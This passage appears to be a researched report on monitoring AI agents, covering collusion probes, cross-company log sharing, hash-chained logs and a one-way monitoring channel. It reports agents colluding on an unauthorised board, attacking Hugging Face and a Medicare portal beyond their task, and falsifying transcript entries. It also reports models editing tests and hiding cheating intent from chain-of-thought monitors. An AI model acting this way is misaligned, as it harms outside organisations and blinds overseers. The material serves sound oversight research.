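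They tested the methods on NARCBench, a benchmark they built for this purpose. They trained detectors on simulated committee discussions in which some agents were told to collude, then applied them to other settings without further training. One setting is a blackjack game in which the agents' messages conceal the coordination. On each of four open-weight models, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in this game. Language-model monitors that read the transcripts without being given examples could not separate colluding runs from honest ones. With examples, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

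The near-perfect scores come from whichever method did best on each model, but an operator would have to choose a method before knowing the outcome. The agents were also told to collude, so a probe might respond partly to the instructions. When Rose and colleagues tried the probes in other researchers' environments, where agents colluded without being told to, the probes transferred only partially. Text monitors would struggle there too, because in one of these environments the transcript mentioned the coordination in only two of 229 collusive episodes.

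*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) reproduced a perfect AUROC on NARCBench's committee discussions, but on the benchmark's more varied tasks, which include sabotaged code reviews, the best methods reached 0.79 to 0.85. At a nominal false positive rate of 1 per cent, they caught only 17 to 23 per cent of collusion. No test set had more than 36 honest runs, so a detector could meet the 1 per cent limit only by raising no false alarms, and its true false positive rate could still be about 8 per cent.

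An operator can use these probes only if she has activations from every relevant agent. She can collect them if she runs all the agents on open-weight models. If the agents belong to different companies, probably nobody has activations from all of them.

### Which organisation holds which log

In August 2026, the Australian government published a framework it had commissioned from Gradient Institute, a research organisation. The framework, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), divides deployments into three tiers according to how much governance the agents share. The last column of this table is inferred from who runs the agents in each tier.

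| Tier | Who sets the rules | Logs that one organisation can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | Those of all the agents, so both sides of every exchange |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment | Its own, and others' only if the rules provide for it |
| Open environment | No central authority | Its own, including whatever outside agents send it |

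An insurer whose own agents process a claim from start to finish is in the first tier. If it joins a marketplace where repair firms' agents offer quotes, it moves to the second. Its log then records the quotes but not how the repair firms' agents arrived at them. If its agents deal with unknown agents on the open internet, the insurer may not know which company to ask for a log.

Reid and colleagues advise organisations to identify the limits of their own reach. They argue that some gaps are beyond what individual companies or voluntary coalitions can close, and they list standards for identifying agents as part of the missing infrastructure.

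### Linking and exchanging logs

One way to connect records is a *shared trace identifier*. The first agent creates a random number for a job and attaches it to each request. Every later agent copies the number into its own log and into any requests it makes. An investigator can then ask each company for the entries with that number. In the refund example, a shared identifier would link the change of bank details to the refund.

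Every company has to copy the job's number correctly and keep its logs long enough, since one omission can make it impossible to link the companies' logs. Because each job gets a new number, the numbers also can't connect a person's separate sessions. To connect those, companies would need an identifier that stays the same over time, which would also let them follow the person's unrelated activities.

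Companies could limit the intrusion by exchanging scores without the underlying records. Suppose the harmful user's 12 sessions include ten with the revealing question and two without, and three providers hold four sessions each. The providers' scores might be 256, 16 and 16. None reaches the threshold of 10,000, but their product is 65,536, the score one provider would have calculated from all 12 sessions. The providers would still need to know that the three accounts belonged to one person.

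Exchanging scores wouldn't help the shop. Each of its logs gives a likelihood ratio of 1 for every customer, so their product is also 1. When the evidence lies entirely in the relationship between two logs, somebody has to compare the original records.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how regulators in some markets already screen many firms' bids together to find cartels, sometimes with methods that work even when only some bidders collude. It also reports that collusion thrives when outside monitoring is weak or fragmented.

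The same research suggests that logs can be shared too widely. Detailed market data can help firms monitor one another's prices and so keep a cartel together, and authorities sometimes restrict such data for that reason. Competing companies would therefore do better to send sensitive logs to a supervisor than to one another. But the supervisor would then hold everyone's confidential records in one place, which creates a security risk.

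### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in the attack.

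Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, sets out how the two companies came to understand what had happened. Together with METR's dates, his account gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's agents are already using unauthorised message boards during training |
| 8 July | Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation start the main board |
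| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which then cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents, and OpenAI asks whether it is affected too |
| 19 July | OpenAI discovers an attack on one of its own systems and links it to the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face for help in revoking Hugging Face credentials that it found during its investigation, learns that the company has already revoked them, and realises that both are investigating the same incident |

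If the anomaly began with the main board, OpenAI's detection delay was 11 days. Hugging Face was much faster. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, without knowing who was responsible.

Each company held evidence that the other needed. Hugging Face could see what the intruders did on its servers, and it later reconstructed 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. However, it couldn't see the agents' instructions or reasoning. OpenAI had both, along with the contents of the message board, but took four days to connect them to Hugging Face's disclosure. A shared trace identifier might have shortened that delay, though only if the agents' requests had still carried it when they reached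 Hugging Face.

OpenAI's own evidence was also split between separate records. Each transcript showed one agent's reasoning and actions, including its contact with the board, while the board held messages from all its users without the reasoning behind them. To reconstruct the incident, METR had to trace messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

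Unlike in the refund example, many of the individual records in this incident were suspicious by themselves. METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A monitor that read one agent's chain of thought could probably have raised an alarm, but it couldn't have revealed that hundreds of others were involved. OpenAI contends in its technical report that its production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is plausible, but it is a judgement after the fact, and an operator would also need to know how often the same safeguards raise alarms on harmless evaluations.

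There had been earlier opportunities too. Axios' headline was *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the activities leading up to the breach to May. Fortune also reports that OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of agents' reasoning and tool use.

Analysing the combined records was expensive. METR received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI over six days, or about $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went on other analysis. People could not have read so much in that time, so METR delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they often adopted the perspective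 of the agent whose transcript they were reading. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the agents doing the reading may have shared some of the faults they were looking for.

The final record was large but incomplete. METR estimates that it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board during the main period. Some agents had also communicated elsewhere, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. As far as METR could tell, all of these entries were small tests. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face published its reconstruction on 27 July, later corrected the duration of the attack and the description of the datasets, and on 30 July corrected its statement about third-party involvement.

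## How training changes what a monitor can see

Missing logs and scattered records limit what an operator can learn about a system, and training can create further gaps by changing how the system behaves. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the scorer sees only part of what happened, training favours responses that look good in that part.

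Suppose a pharmacist pays a technician a bonus for every day the front thermometer reads 4 °C. The technician can earn it by repairing the refrigerator or by putting an ice pack next to the thermometer. Both produce the same reading, but the ice pack is less work.

### Feedback from an evaluator with a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the consequences for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of runs and their preferences determine the reward. Let G be the true value of a run, and G_obs the value that an evaluator expects after seeing her part of it. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it trains the model to maximise the average of G_obs instead of the average of G. Compared with the best possible model, the trained model can then go wrong in two ways:

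- In *deceptive inflation*, the evaluator's average overestimate is larger, and the model looks better to her.
- In *overjustification*, the evaluator's average underestimate is smaller, but the model's true performance is worse.

The main theorem is that if the model that looks best is not the model that is best, it must show at least one of these failures. The proof uses the fact that the average G_obs minus the average G equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference is larger for the model that looks best, because it has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the model that is best. Its average overestimate must therefore be higher, or its average underestimate lower.

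The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the model that looks best. It also assumes that the evaluator's choices follow a fixed formula, so that the better she expects a run to be, the more often she prefers it. She doesn't know how the model chooses its actions. If she knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly, her estimates would be right on average and the problem would disappear. The definitions don't require the model to intend to deceive anyone.

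In one of the researchers' examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install a second package. The evaluator reads only the log. If the log doesn't mention the second package, she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the installation failed and the agent hid the error message, and a 50 per cent chance that the agent never tried. The values below leave out the reward for the driver.

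| What happened with the second package | What the log contains | True value | Value the evaluator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't try | Nothing | 0 | −3 |
| It failed and the error was logged | An error | −5 | −5 |
| It failed and the agent hid the error | Nothing | −6 | −3 |

Hiding the error makes the outcome one point worse but look two points better. Successful installations look the same either way, so training favours hiding errors. If the evaluator thinks there is a probability p that a log showing no error hides a failure, she values that log at −6p, compared with −5 for a log that shows the error. Hiding errors therefore looks better whenever p is below about 83 per cent.

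More suspicion can cause the other failure. Suppose p is 90 per cent and the package installs successfully only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after installing the driver. A silent log now scores −5.4, which is worse than an openly logged failure. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, to avoid looking as if it has hidden something.

Lang and colleagues also tried training with information about what the evaluator saw and believed. In four tests with a simulated evaluator, this produced the best behaviour three times, while standard RLHF never did. They attribute one of the three successes to luck. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so even with this information, no amount of feedback can show how the evaluator would value each case. Developers would also need to know what a real evaluator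 believes, which is much harder than with a simulated one. Alternatively, they could pay for some evaluations with full access and combine them with cheaper partial ones.

### From tampering benchmarks to real training

The technician's ice pack is an example of *measurement tampering*, in which a system changes the measurements without achieving what they are supposed to measure. In 2023, researchers at Redwood Research built four text datasets to test whether detectors could tell real successes from cases in which tampering had made every measurement look successful. The researchers had built the tampering into those datasets, but within two years developers were finding similar behaviour that models had learned during training.

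For a coding agent, the measurements are usually automated tests. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes how one of OpenAI's most advanced models learned two ways to pass tests without doing the work. The behaviour spread to nearly every training task. A monitor that read the model's reasoning and actions caught 95 per cent of these cases, while one that read only its actions caught 60 per cent. Engineers then fixed the bugs that had made the shortcuts possible, and the model used them much less often.

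### Penalising what the monitor reads

Baker and colleagues next tested whether a monitor could prevent cheating as well as detect it. They trained a less advanced model on coding tasks in which it could edit the tests but was instructed not to. A run counted as cheating if the code passed every test but failed at least one after the researchers undid the edits.

When the reward depended only on passing the tests, cheating increased steadily but remained easy to detect. A GPT-4o monitor that read only the reasoning eventually caught nearly all of it, without being trained to improve, because the model being trained stated its plans more and more openly.

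The researchers then added the monitor's verdict to the reward, so that reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat lowered the score. This helped at first. The model became more capable and cheated no more than the model trained without the penalty. With further training, it still cheated at a significant rate but learned to produce reasoning that looked harmless to the monitor. The penalty depended on the reasoning, so the model could avoid it by not cheating or by not mentioning its intention to cheat.

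Fixing the bugs that a monitor finds might have a weaker effect of the same kind, because the shortcuts that survive are the ones it missed. Baker and colleagues found no evidence of this. They advise developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if the resulting model is slightly less capable or costs more to run. They also suggest showing users a summary, so that developers needn't train the reasoning itself to be fit to show them. Hiding the reasoning from operators may therefore help developers keep their own view of it, though it leaves operators with less to monitor.

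### How much the reasoning can tell a monitor

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* sets a limit on the uplift δ, the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains from seeing the reasoning as well as the prompt:

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2·I(Y;Z|X))

X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought, and Y is the property that the monitor has to predict, such as whether the model cheated. The *conditional mutual information* I(Y;Z|X) is the average KL divergence between the best prediction of Y from X and Z and the best prediction from X alone.

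Suppose the prompt alone suggests a 50 per cent chance of cheating. In half of the runs, the reasoning raises this to 60 per cent, and in the other half it lowers it to 40 per cent. The best monitor's accuracy rises from 50 to 60 per cent, an uplift of 10 points. The mutual information is 0.020, which gives a limit of 20 points. The gain can't exceed the total variation distance between the two predictions, so we can halve the limit to almost exactly 10 points.

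If the mutual information between the reasoning and the output is zero, the reasoning can't help any monitor. But reasoning that is informative about the output may still be uninformative about the property that matters. For example, it might reveal which variable names the model will use in its code but not whether the code cheats.

A real monitor may also do worse than the best possible one. The paper proves that the loss in accuracy is at most √(2ε), where ε is no larger than the sum of two errors:

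- The *information gap* measures how badly the monitor predicts the output from the reasoning. A monitor has a large gap if it can't follow the model's shorthand.
- The *elicitation error* measures how badly the monitor judges the property when it knows the output. A monitor might correctly predict that a program will return fixed answers but fail to recognise this as cheating.

Using a copy of the model as its own monitor removes the information gap, because the copy predicts the output exactly as the original does. Elicitation error remains, and the copy may share the original's blind spots. The researchers expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which have little ability to reason in a private code. If so, a more capable monitor or clearer instructions should help.

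### A reward for informative reasoning

The same researchers tried to preserve monitorability by rewarding mutual information between the reasoning and the output. This doesn't require anyone to label cheating. For each prompt, the training process does the following:

1. Generate 16 chains of thought, each with an output.
2. Calculate the probability of an output given its own chain of thought.
3. Calculate the average probability of that output given each of the 16 chains.
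4. Reward the logarithm of the first number divided by the second, adjusted for length and up to a maximum.

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the score before adjustment is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If it is equally probable after all 16 chains, the score is zero.

This reward was tested on three tasks, each with a flaw in its grading. In a coding task, the model could pass two visible tests with code that failed a hidden third. In a mathematics task, the grader accepted some wrong answers, and the instructions hinted at this. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, and the grader checked only that the result compiled. The models and the monitor were all versions of Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters, and the monitor saw only the prompt and the reasoning.

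Each cell gives the share of outputs that cheated, followed by the monitor's accuracy, at the end of training.

| What the reward included | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 96% / 92% | 99% / 32% | 85% / 16% |
| Task score and monitor's approval | 72% / 28% | 97% / 6% | 98% / 1% |
| Both, plus mutual information | 12% / 89% | 1% / 94% | 26% / 51% |

The second row agrees with OpenAI's experiment. When the monitor's approval became part of the reward, the models kept cheating and the monitor almost stopped detecting it. In Lean, the monitor caught at most about 1 per cent of the cheating.

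The third row shows that the added reward greatly reduced cheating, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor could detect the remaining cheating. In mathematics, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been 99 per cent accurate, while the real one was 94 per cent accurate. In coding, the silent monitor would have scored 88 per cent and the real one 89 per cent. In Lean, the scores were 74 per cent for the silent monitor and 51 per cent for the real one.

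Other measurements give some evidence that the added reward lets a monitor see more. In a separate coding test with a 3-billion-parameter model, it generally reduced the share of cheating that the monitor missed, but it produced more false alarms. A language model also rated how completely the reasoning explained each answer, from 0 to 4. Compared with training on the task score alone, the added reward raised the average rating from 0.8 to 2.6 in coding and from 1.0 to 2.5 in Lean. In mathematics it raised the average from 2.1 to 3.3, but training for the monitor's approval produced nearly the same rating. The monitor was right only 6 per cent of the time after that training, so reasoning can look complete and still mislead.

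The model trained with this reward also produced fewer correct outputs than one trained with a flawless grader. The figures were 71 and 78 per cent in coding, 19 and 24 per cent in mathematics, and 23 and 34 per cent in Lean.

A model could try to raise its mutual information by copying the answer into its reasoning. In Lean, 53 per cent of chains contained the complete output, but deleting the copied passages barely changed the monitor's accuracy. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, was told that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, and then trained. The share of chains that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 4 to 55 per cent, although a language-model judge found an explicit attempt to exploit the reward in only about 1 per cent.

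Private codes are a deeper problem, because the reward measures how informative the reasoning is to the model itself. In a test designed to encourage such codes, one of five runs produced reasoning that the monitor couldn't read, and that run had the highest mutual information. The model also failed at its task, so the code was of little use to it. Calculating the reward with the monitor's predictions might prevent private codes, but the researchers didn't test that.

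### Does ordinary training hide reasoning?

In the first row of the table, training did not penalise the reasoning, yet the monitor missed most of the cheating in mathematics and Lean. The researchers conclude that reasoning can become misleading even without pressure from a monitor. They inspected some of the outputs and found plausible working followed by an answer that exploited the grader.

However, the fall in accuracy during training exaggerates how much the monitor's ability to catch cheating declined. In a repeat of the Lean experiment with Gemma-4-12B, the monitor's accuracy fell from 73 to 17 per cent while cheating rose from 6 to 83 per cent. The initial 73 per cent mostly reflects how often the monitor cleared honest outputs, since nearly all outputs were honest at that stage. By the end, the monitor was catching at most a fifth of the cheating, but it may not have caught much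 more at the start.

The coding result is also less reassuring than its 92 per cent accuracy suggests. The monitor was instructed to treat the lack of a detailed general solution as a sign of cheating, so it could classify a model correctly even if the model explained very little. An operator can use the same rule, but it will also flag honest models that reason briefly.

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied ordinary reinforcement learning, with no deliberate flaw in the grading. They trained two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on different kinds of data and rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting. Periodically during training, they measured g-mean², which combines a monitor's two kinds of error, mainly by testing whether the models' reasoning revealed the influence of hints.

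| Training data | Best gain in first 300 steps | Further change, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability usually improved early, then levelled off or declined slightly. The early gains are measured from the starting score to the best score in the period, so random variation makes them look somewhat larger than they are. The averages also hide some losses. Training the larger model on science made it significantly harder to monitor on coding questions and on tests of deliberate underperformance.

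More capable models weren't consistently easier to monitor. Xiong and colleagues link the gains mainly to more uniform responses and closer attention to the prompt, and found little sign that the models relied more on their written reasoning. This might explain why the gains stop, since a model can become more uniform only up to a point. It also means improvement on hint tests may not carry over to other kinds of misbehaviour.

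These results are compatible because the experiments rewarded different things. When the grader is sound, a model gains nothing by cheating, and training may make its reasoning easier to follow. The outcome seems to depend on the task when the grader is flawed. OpenAI's agent had to edit files to cheat, and it wrote down its plan. In the mathematics task, the model could work through a problem normally and change only the final answer, which required no written plan. This explanation is plausible but untested. Also, none of these experiments used a model as capable as those companies now deploy.

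### Training models to mention what influenced them

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models directly to describe how information in their prompts influences them. They first examined how researchers measure that ability. In the earlier example, a hint raised the frequency of an answer from 20 to 60 per cent, and a monitor that flagged half of those answers scored 75 per cent. Fu and colleagues prove that this score is only an upper limit, so the monitor caught at most 75 per cent of the answers that the hint caused.

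Out of 100 runs with the hint, 60 give the answer, and at least 40 of those do so because of the hint. The monitor flags 30 of the 60. If all 30 are among the 40, it caught 75 per cent of them. But if it flagged the 20 runs that would have given the answer anyway, it caught only ten of the 40, or 25 per cent. Running more trials wouldn't narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same run both with and without the hint.

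The researchers then compared three training methods:

- In *supervised fine-tuning*, a copy of the model received extra guidance on explaining an influence and wrote example responses. The model then trained on those examples without the guidance.
- In *reinforcement learning*, the model earned 4 points when it showed the targeted behaviour and its reasoning attributed that behaviour to the influence. It lost 2 points when only one of these was true, and otherwise scored zero.
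- In *on-policy self-distillation*, the model wrote its own responses, and a copy with extra guidance indicated which words it would have found more likely.

They applied each method to three models with 4 to 24 billion parameters and used three monitors, which gave 27 comparisons. The average score improved in all 27 under the upper limit on detection and in 26 under the lower one, though some gains were negligible. The largest gain came from reinforcement learning on Mistral Small 3.2, whose score with one monitor rose from 46 to 76 out of 100 under the upper limit and from 37 to 62 under the lower.

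One example involved a privacy app that secretly collected user data. The original model's reasoning rejected the pressure to mislead customers, but its answer still promoted the app's privacy. Three monitors judged the reasoning four times each and recognised the pressure's influence on the answer in only one of the 12 judgments. After training by any of the three methods, the model still gave the misleading answer, but its reasoning linked the answer to the pressure for downloads, and the monitors recognised the influence in all 12 judgments.

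The model became easier to monitor without becoming more honest towards customers. The reinforcement-learning reward could encourage misconduct, because a model scores 4 points for openly giving in to pressure to deceive and zero for ignoring the pressure. A developer would need a separate reward for good behaviour, and would have to check that the two rewards together didn't recreate the incentive to hide misconduct. Fu and colleagues didn't test whether their models would still disclose influences when a prompt told them to conceal their reasons or avoid a monitor.

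## Missing, late or altered records

A model that openly states what influenced it helps an operator only if its words reach her unchanged and soon enough for her to act. Her record of the system therefore needs three properties:

- *Completeness:* the record contains every event of the kind it is meant to cover.
- *Integrity:* nobody can change or remove an entry unnoticed.
- *Timeliness:* a person or program reads the entries in time to do something about them.

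Each property can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the pharmacist's thermometer saves a reading every ten minutes. If its battery dies overnight, the record is incomplete. If a technician changes a reading of 11 °C to 4 °C, the record loses its integrity. If the readings are complete and correct but the pharmacist doesn't look at them until Monday, medicines that got too warm on Saturday will already have spoiled.

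### A chain of three log entries

Engineers can protect a log's integrity with a *hash function*, H, which turns an input of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a second input that matches it. A *hash chain* feeds each hash into the next one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), event i)

This example uses a toy hash function because real ones, such as SHA-256, produce numbers too long to work through by hand. The function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds a number that stands for the event, squares the result and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from a hash of 0.

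| Entry | Event | Event's number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent looks up an order | 12 | (7 × 0 + 12)² = 144 | 144 |
| 2 | Agent changes the bank details | 45 | (7 × 144 + 45)² = 1,108,809 | 809 |
| 3 | Agent issues a refund | 30 | (7 × 809 + 30)² = 32,410,249 | 249 |

If someone deletes entry 2, an auditor will calculate the refund's hash from the entry that now comes before it. Since (7 × 144 + 30)² = 1,077,444, she gets 444 instead of the stored 249. If someone deletes entry 1, the hash for the bank details is 25 instead of 809. Editing an entry causes the same kind of mismatch.

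Deleting entry 3 causes no mismatch, because the remaining hashes, 144 and 809, still agree with their entries. Deleting entry 2 also goes unnoticed if the person then replaces the refund's hash with 444. To detect either change, the auditor needs a copy of the latest hash, 249, stored where the person altering the log can't reach it. Without that copy, anyone who can write to the log can rebuild the whole chain undetected.

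The outside copy protects only the entries that existed when the software made it. If the software sends out a new hash every hour, someone could still remove up to an hour of recent entries undetected. Sending a hash after every entry removes most of this risk but creates more traffic.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that the software never logged. If the agent also exported the customer list with a tool that wasn't connected to the log, the three entries and the final hash would be the same as without the export. The chain also doesn't check whether an entry is true. In the Hugging Face incident, agents falsified some transcript entries, and a chain would have preserved any that were already false when the software hashed them.

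To find missing events, an operator has to compare the log with a record from a different source, such as a recording of system calls. If a payment service lists 35 refunds and the agent's log contains 34, the log is missing at least one refund even though its hashes all agree.

### Monitoring through a one-way channel

The outside copy is safest where the agent can't read it and can write to it only indirectly. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) proposes such an arrangement, called silent monitoring, for tests of advanced AI agents. The monitor sits outside the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works. It collects the agent's actions, tool calls and network activity through a one-way channel, and sends its findings separately to a human evaluator and a protected store.

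The monitor never queries the agent, changes its inputs or rewards, or saves findings where the agent could read them. If the findings reached the agent, it might detect the monitoring and behave differently. Keeping the findings out of the agent's rewards also removes the incentive that led OpenAI's model to write harmless-looking reasoning while it cheated.

This lets evaluators watch a problem develop. If an agent leaves an inner sandbox but is still inside a controlled environment, an alert can prompt closer observation without ending the test. Under Lu's conditions, evaluators stop if the activity could affect real systems or people outside the test, if it exceeds the agreed limits, or if they can no longer monitor it adequately. The last condition applies even if nothing looks wrong.

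Recording more detail takes more computing power, storage and review time. The monitor doesn't correct the agent, so separate controls have to stop it when necessary. A one-way channel can't prevent the agent from guessing that it is being observed, so those controls must work even if it does. Evaluators also can't ask follow-up questions, even though such questions made models easier to monitor in OpenAI's tests.

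A strictly one-way link also prevents the receiver from asking the sender to repeat a lost message. Numbering the messages lets the evaluator detect that one is missing, but not recover it.

The channel protects records from the agent, but not from the company that runs both the agent and the monitor, so an outside auditor would still want her own copy of the latest hash. Lu's paper describes a design but doesn't test it, so there are no measurements of how much overhead the monitoring adds or how much more it detects.

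### When the readings stop

A detector that looks for error messages won't raise an alert if the recorder fails, because a failed recorder sends none. One remedy is for the recorder to send a regular signal, or *heartbeat*, even when nothing has happened. The operator can then tell whether the agent is inactive or the recorder has failed.

Networks lose some heartbeats, so the operator has to decide how many losses to tolerate before raising an alarm. This table assumes one heartbeat a minute, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being lost.

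| Missed heartbeats before an alarm | Delay after the recorder fails | False alarms for one agent | False alarms for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 1 minute | About 14 a day | About 14,000 a day |
| 2 | 1 to 2 minutes | About one a week | About 143 a day |
| 3 | 2 to 3 minutes | About one every two years | About 1.4 a day |

Waiting for three delays the alarm by two minutes and removes nearly all the false alarms. But real network faults often last several minutes, so the false alarms in the lower rows would be more frequent in practice.

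A plain heartbeat shows only that the recorder is running. If each heartbeat also includes the number of entries and the latest hash, the operator can detect deleted entries as well as missing heartbeats, and she regularly receives a copy of the hash to keep outside the recorder.

Missing records can also be evidence about the agent. Suppose records go missing in 1 per cent of normal minutes and 20 per cent of anomalous ones. A minute with missing records then has a likelihood ratio of 20 and adds ln(20), or about 3.0, to a CUSUM detector's running sum. With the earlier threshold of 9.2, four such minutes in a row would trigger an alarm. If records go missing equally often in both conditions, the ratio is 1 and a missing record adds nothing. An operator rarely knows the rate for anomalous minutes, and successive minutes of one outage aren't independent evidence, so an alarm after four minutes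 is probably too early.

When an important signal is missing, the detector should *abstain*, or report that it can't judge, rather than report that all is well. In the example of the four agent measurements, losing network traffic raised the share of missed anomalies from 16 to 82 per cent. A log that records "no anomaly" in both cases hides this difference. But abstaining is useful only if someone or something else can take over. Cairoli and colleagues' monitors rejected up to 32 per cent of their own predictions as unreliable, even with all their usual inputs.

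When readings are missing, a detector can keep estimating the system's state and widen the range of uncertainty over time. Suppose a refrigerator was at 4 °C when its thermometer failed, and its temperature normally drifts in random hourly steps with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. After n hours the standard deviation is 0.5√n. The chance that the temperature is above 8 °C is negligible after four hours, about 1 per cent after 12 and about 5 per cent after 24. A pharmacist who tolerates a 1 per cent risk therefore has about 12 hours to replace the thermometer. Software that repeated the last reading would show 4 °C indefinitely. The calculation covers only ordinary drift, though, and a failed compressor would warm the refrigerator much faster.

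When an agent's records are missing, the operator can block its potentially most damaging actions, such as payments and deletions, until the records return. A hypothetical group of agents takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 5 per cent are high-risk, and its monitoring is unavailable 1 per cent of the time. Blocking everything during the gaps would delay 100 actions a day, while blocking only high-risk actions would delay five. If one high-risk action in 1,000 is harmful, the narrower rule prevents one harmful action about every 200 days and delays 999 harmless ones in that time. The delays are justified if the harm is an irreversible deletion, but not if it is a duplicate email. The rule prevents more harm if whatever makes an agent misbehave also tends to interrupt its records.

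Stopping the agent completely can also cause problems. Lu points out that another program may start a task when a regular signal from the agent stops. Evaluators have to disable that task first, or hand an essential service to a trusted replacement. They should then check separately that everything has stopped, because programs the agent started may still be running.

### How long discovery took in three companies

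Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta show how long a problem can last when records exist but nobody reads them, or when the evidence is in a different record. All dates are in 2026.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Notice to affected organisations | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
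| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Meta data exposure | Week before 19 March | Within about two hours | Meta was the affected company | By 19 March |

In June, an experimental OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the access was unauthorised. The company has found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

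Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach.

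OpenAI had records of the agent's runs and Services Australia had its own logs, but neither organisation noticed anything in June. Once it knew of the breach, Services Australia checked OpenAI's account against those logs. When the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, he said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

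Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it now thinks partial information is better than none. The email supports this change, because it got an important detail wrong even after a month's wait. It said OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the company's statement of 28 September, as relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), includes credentials among the things the agent retrieved.

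Reviewing old records is also expensive. OpenAI says it is spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with some 7,000 dedicated GPUs. The review goes back to November 2025, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the hearing that this monitoring had let the company alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Medicare's operator had waited 83 days to be notified. The improvement is encouraging, but it is one case described by the company itself, and the article doesn't make clear whether the 48 hours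 began with the hack or with its discovery.

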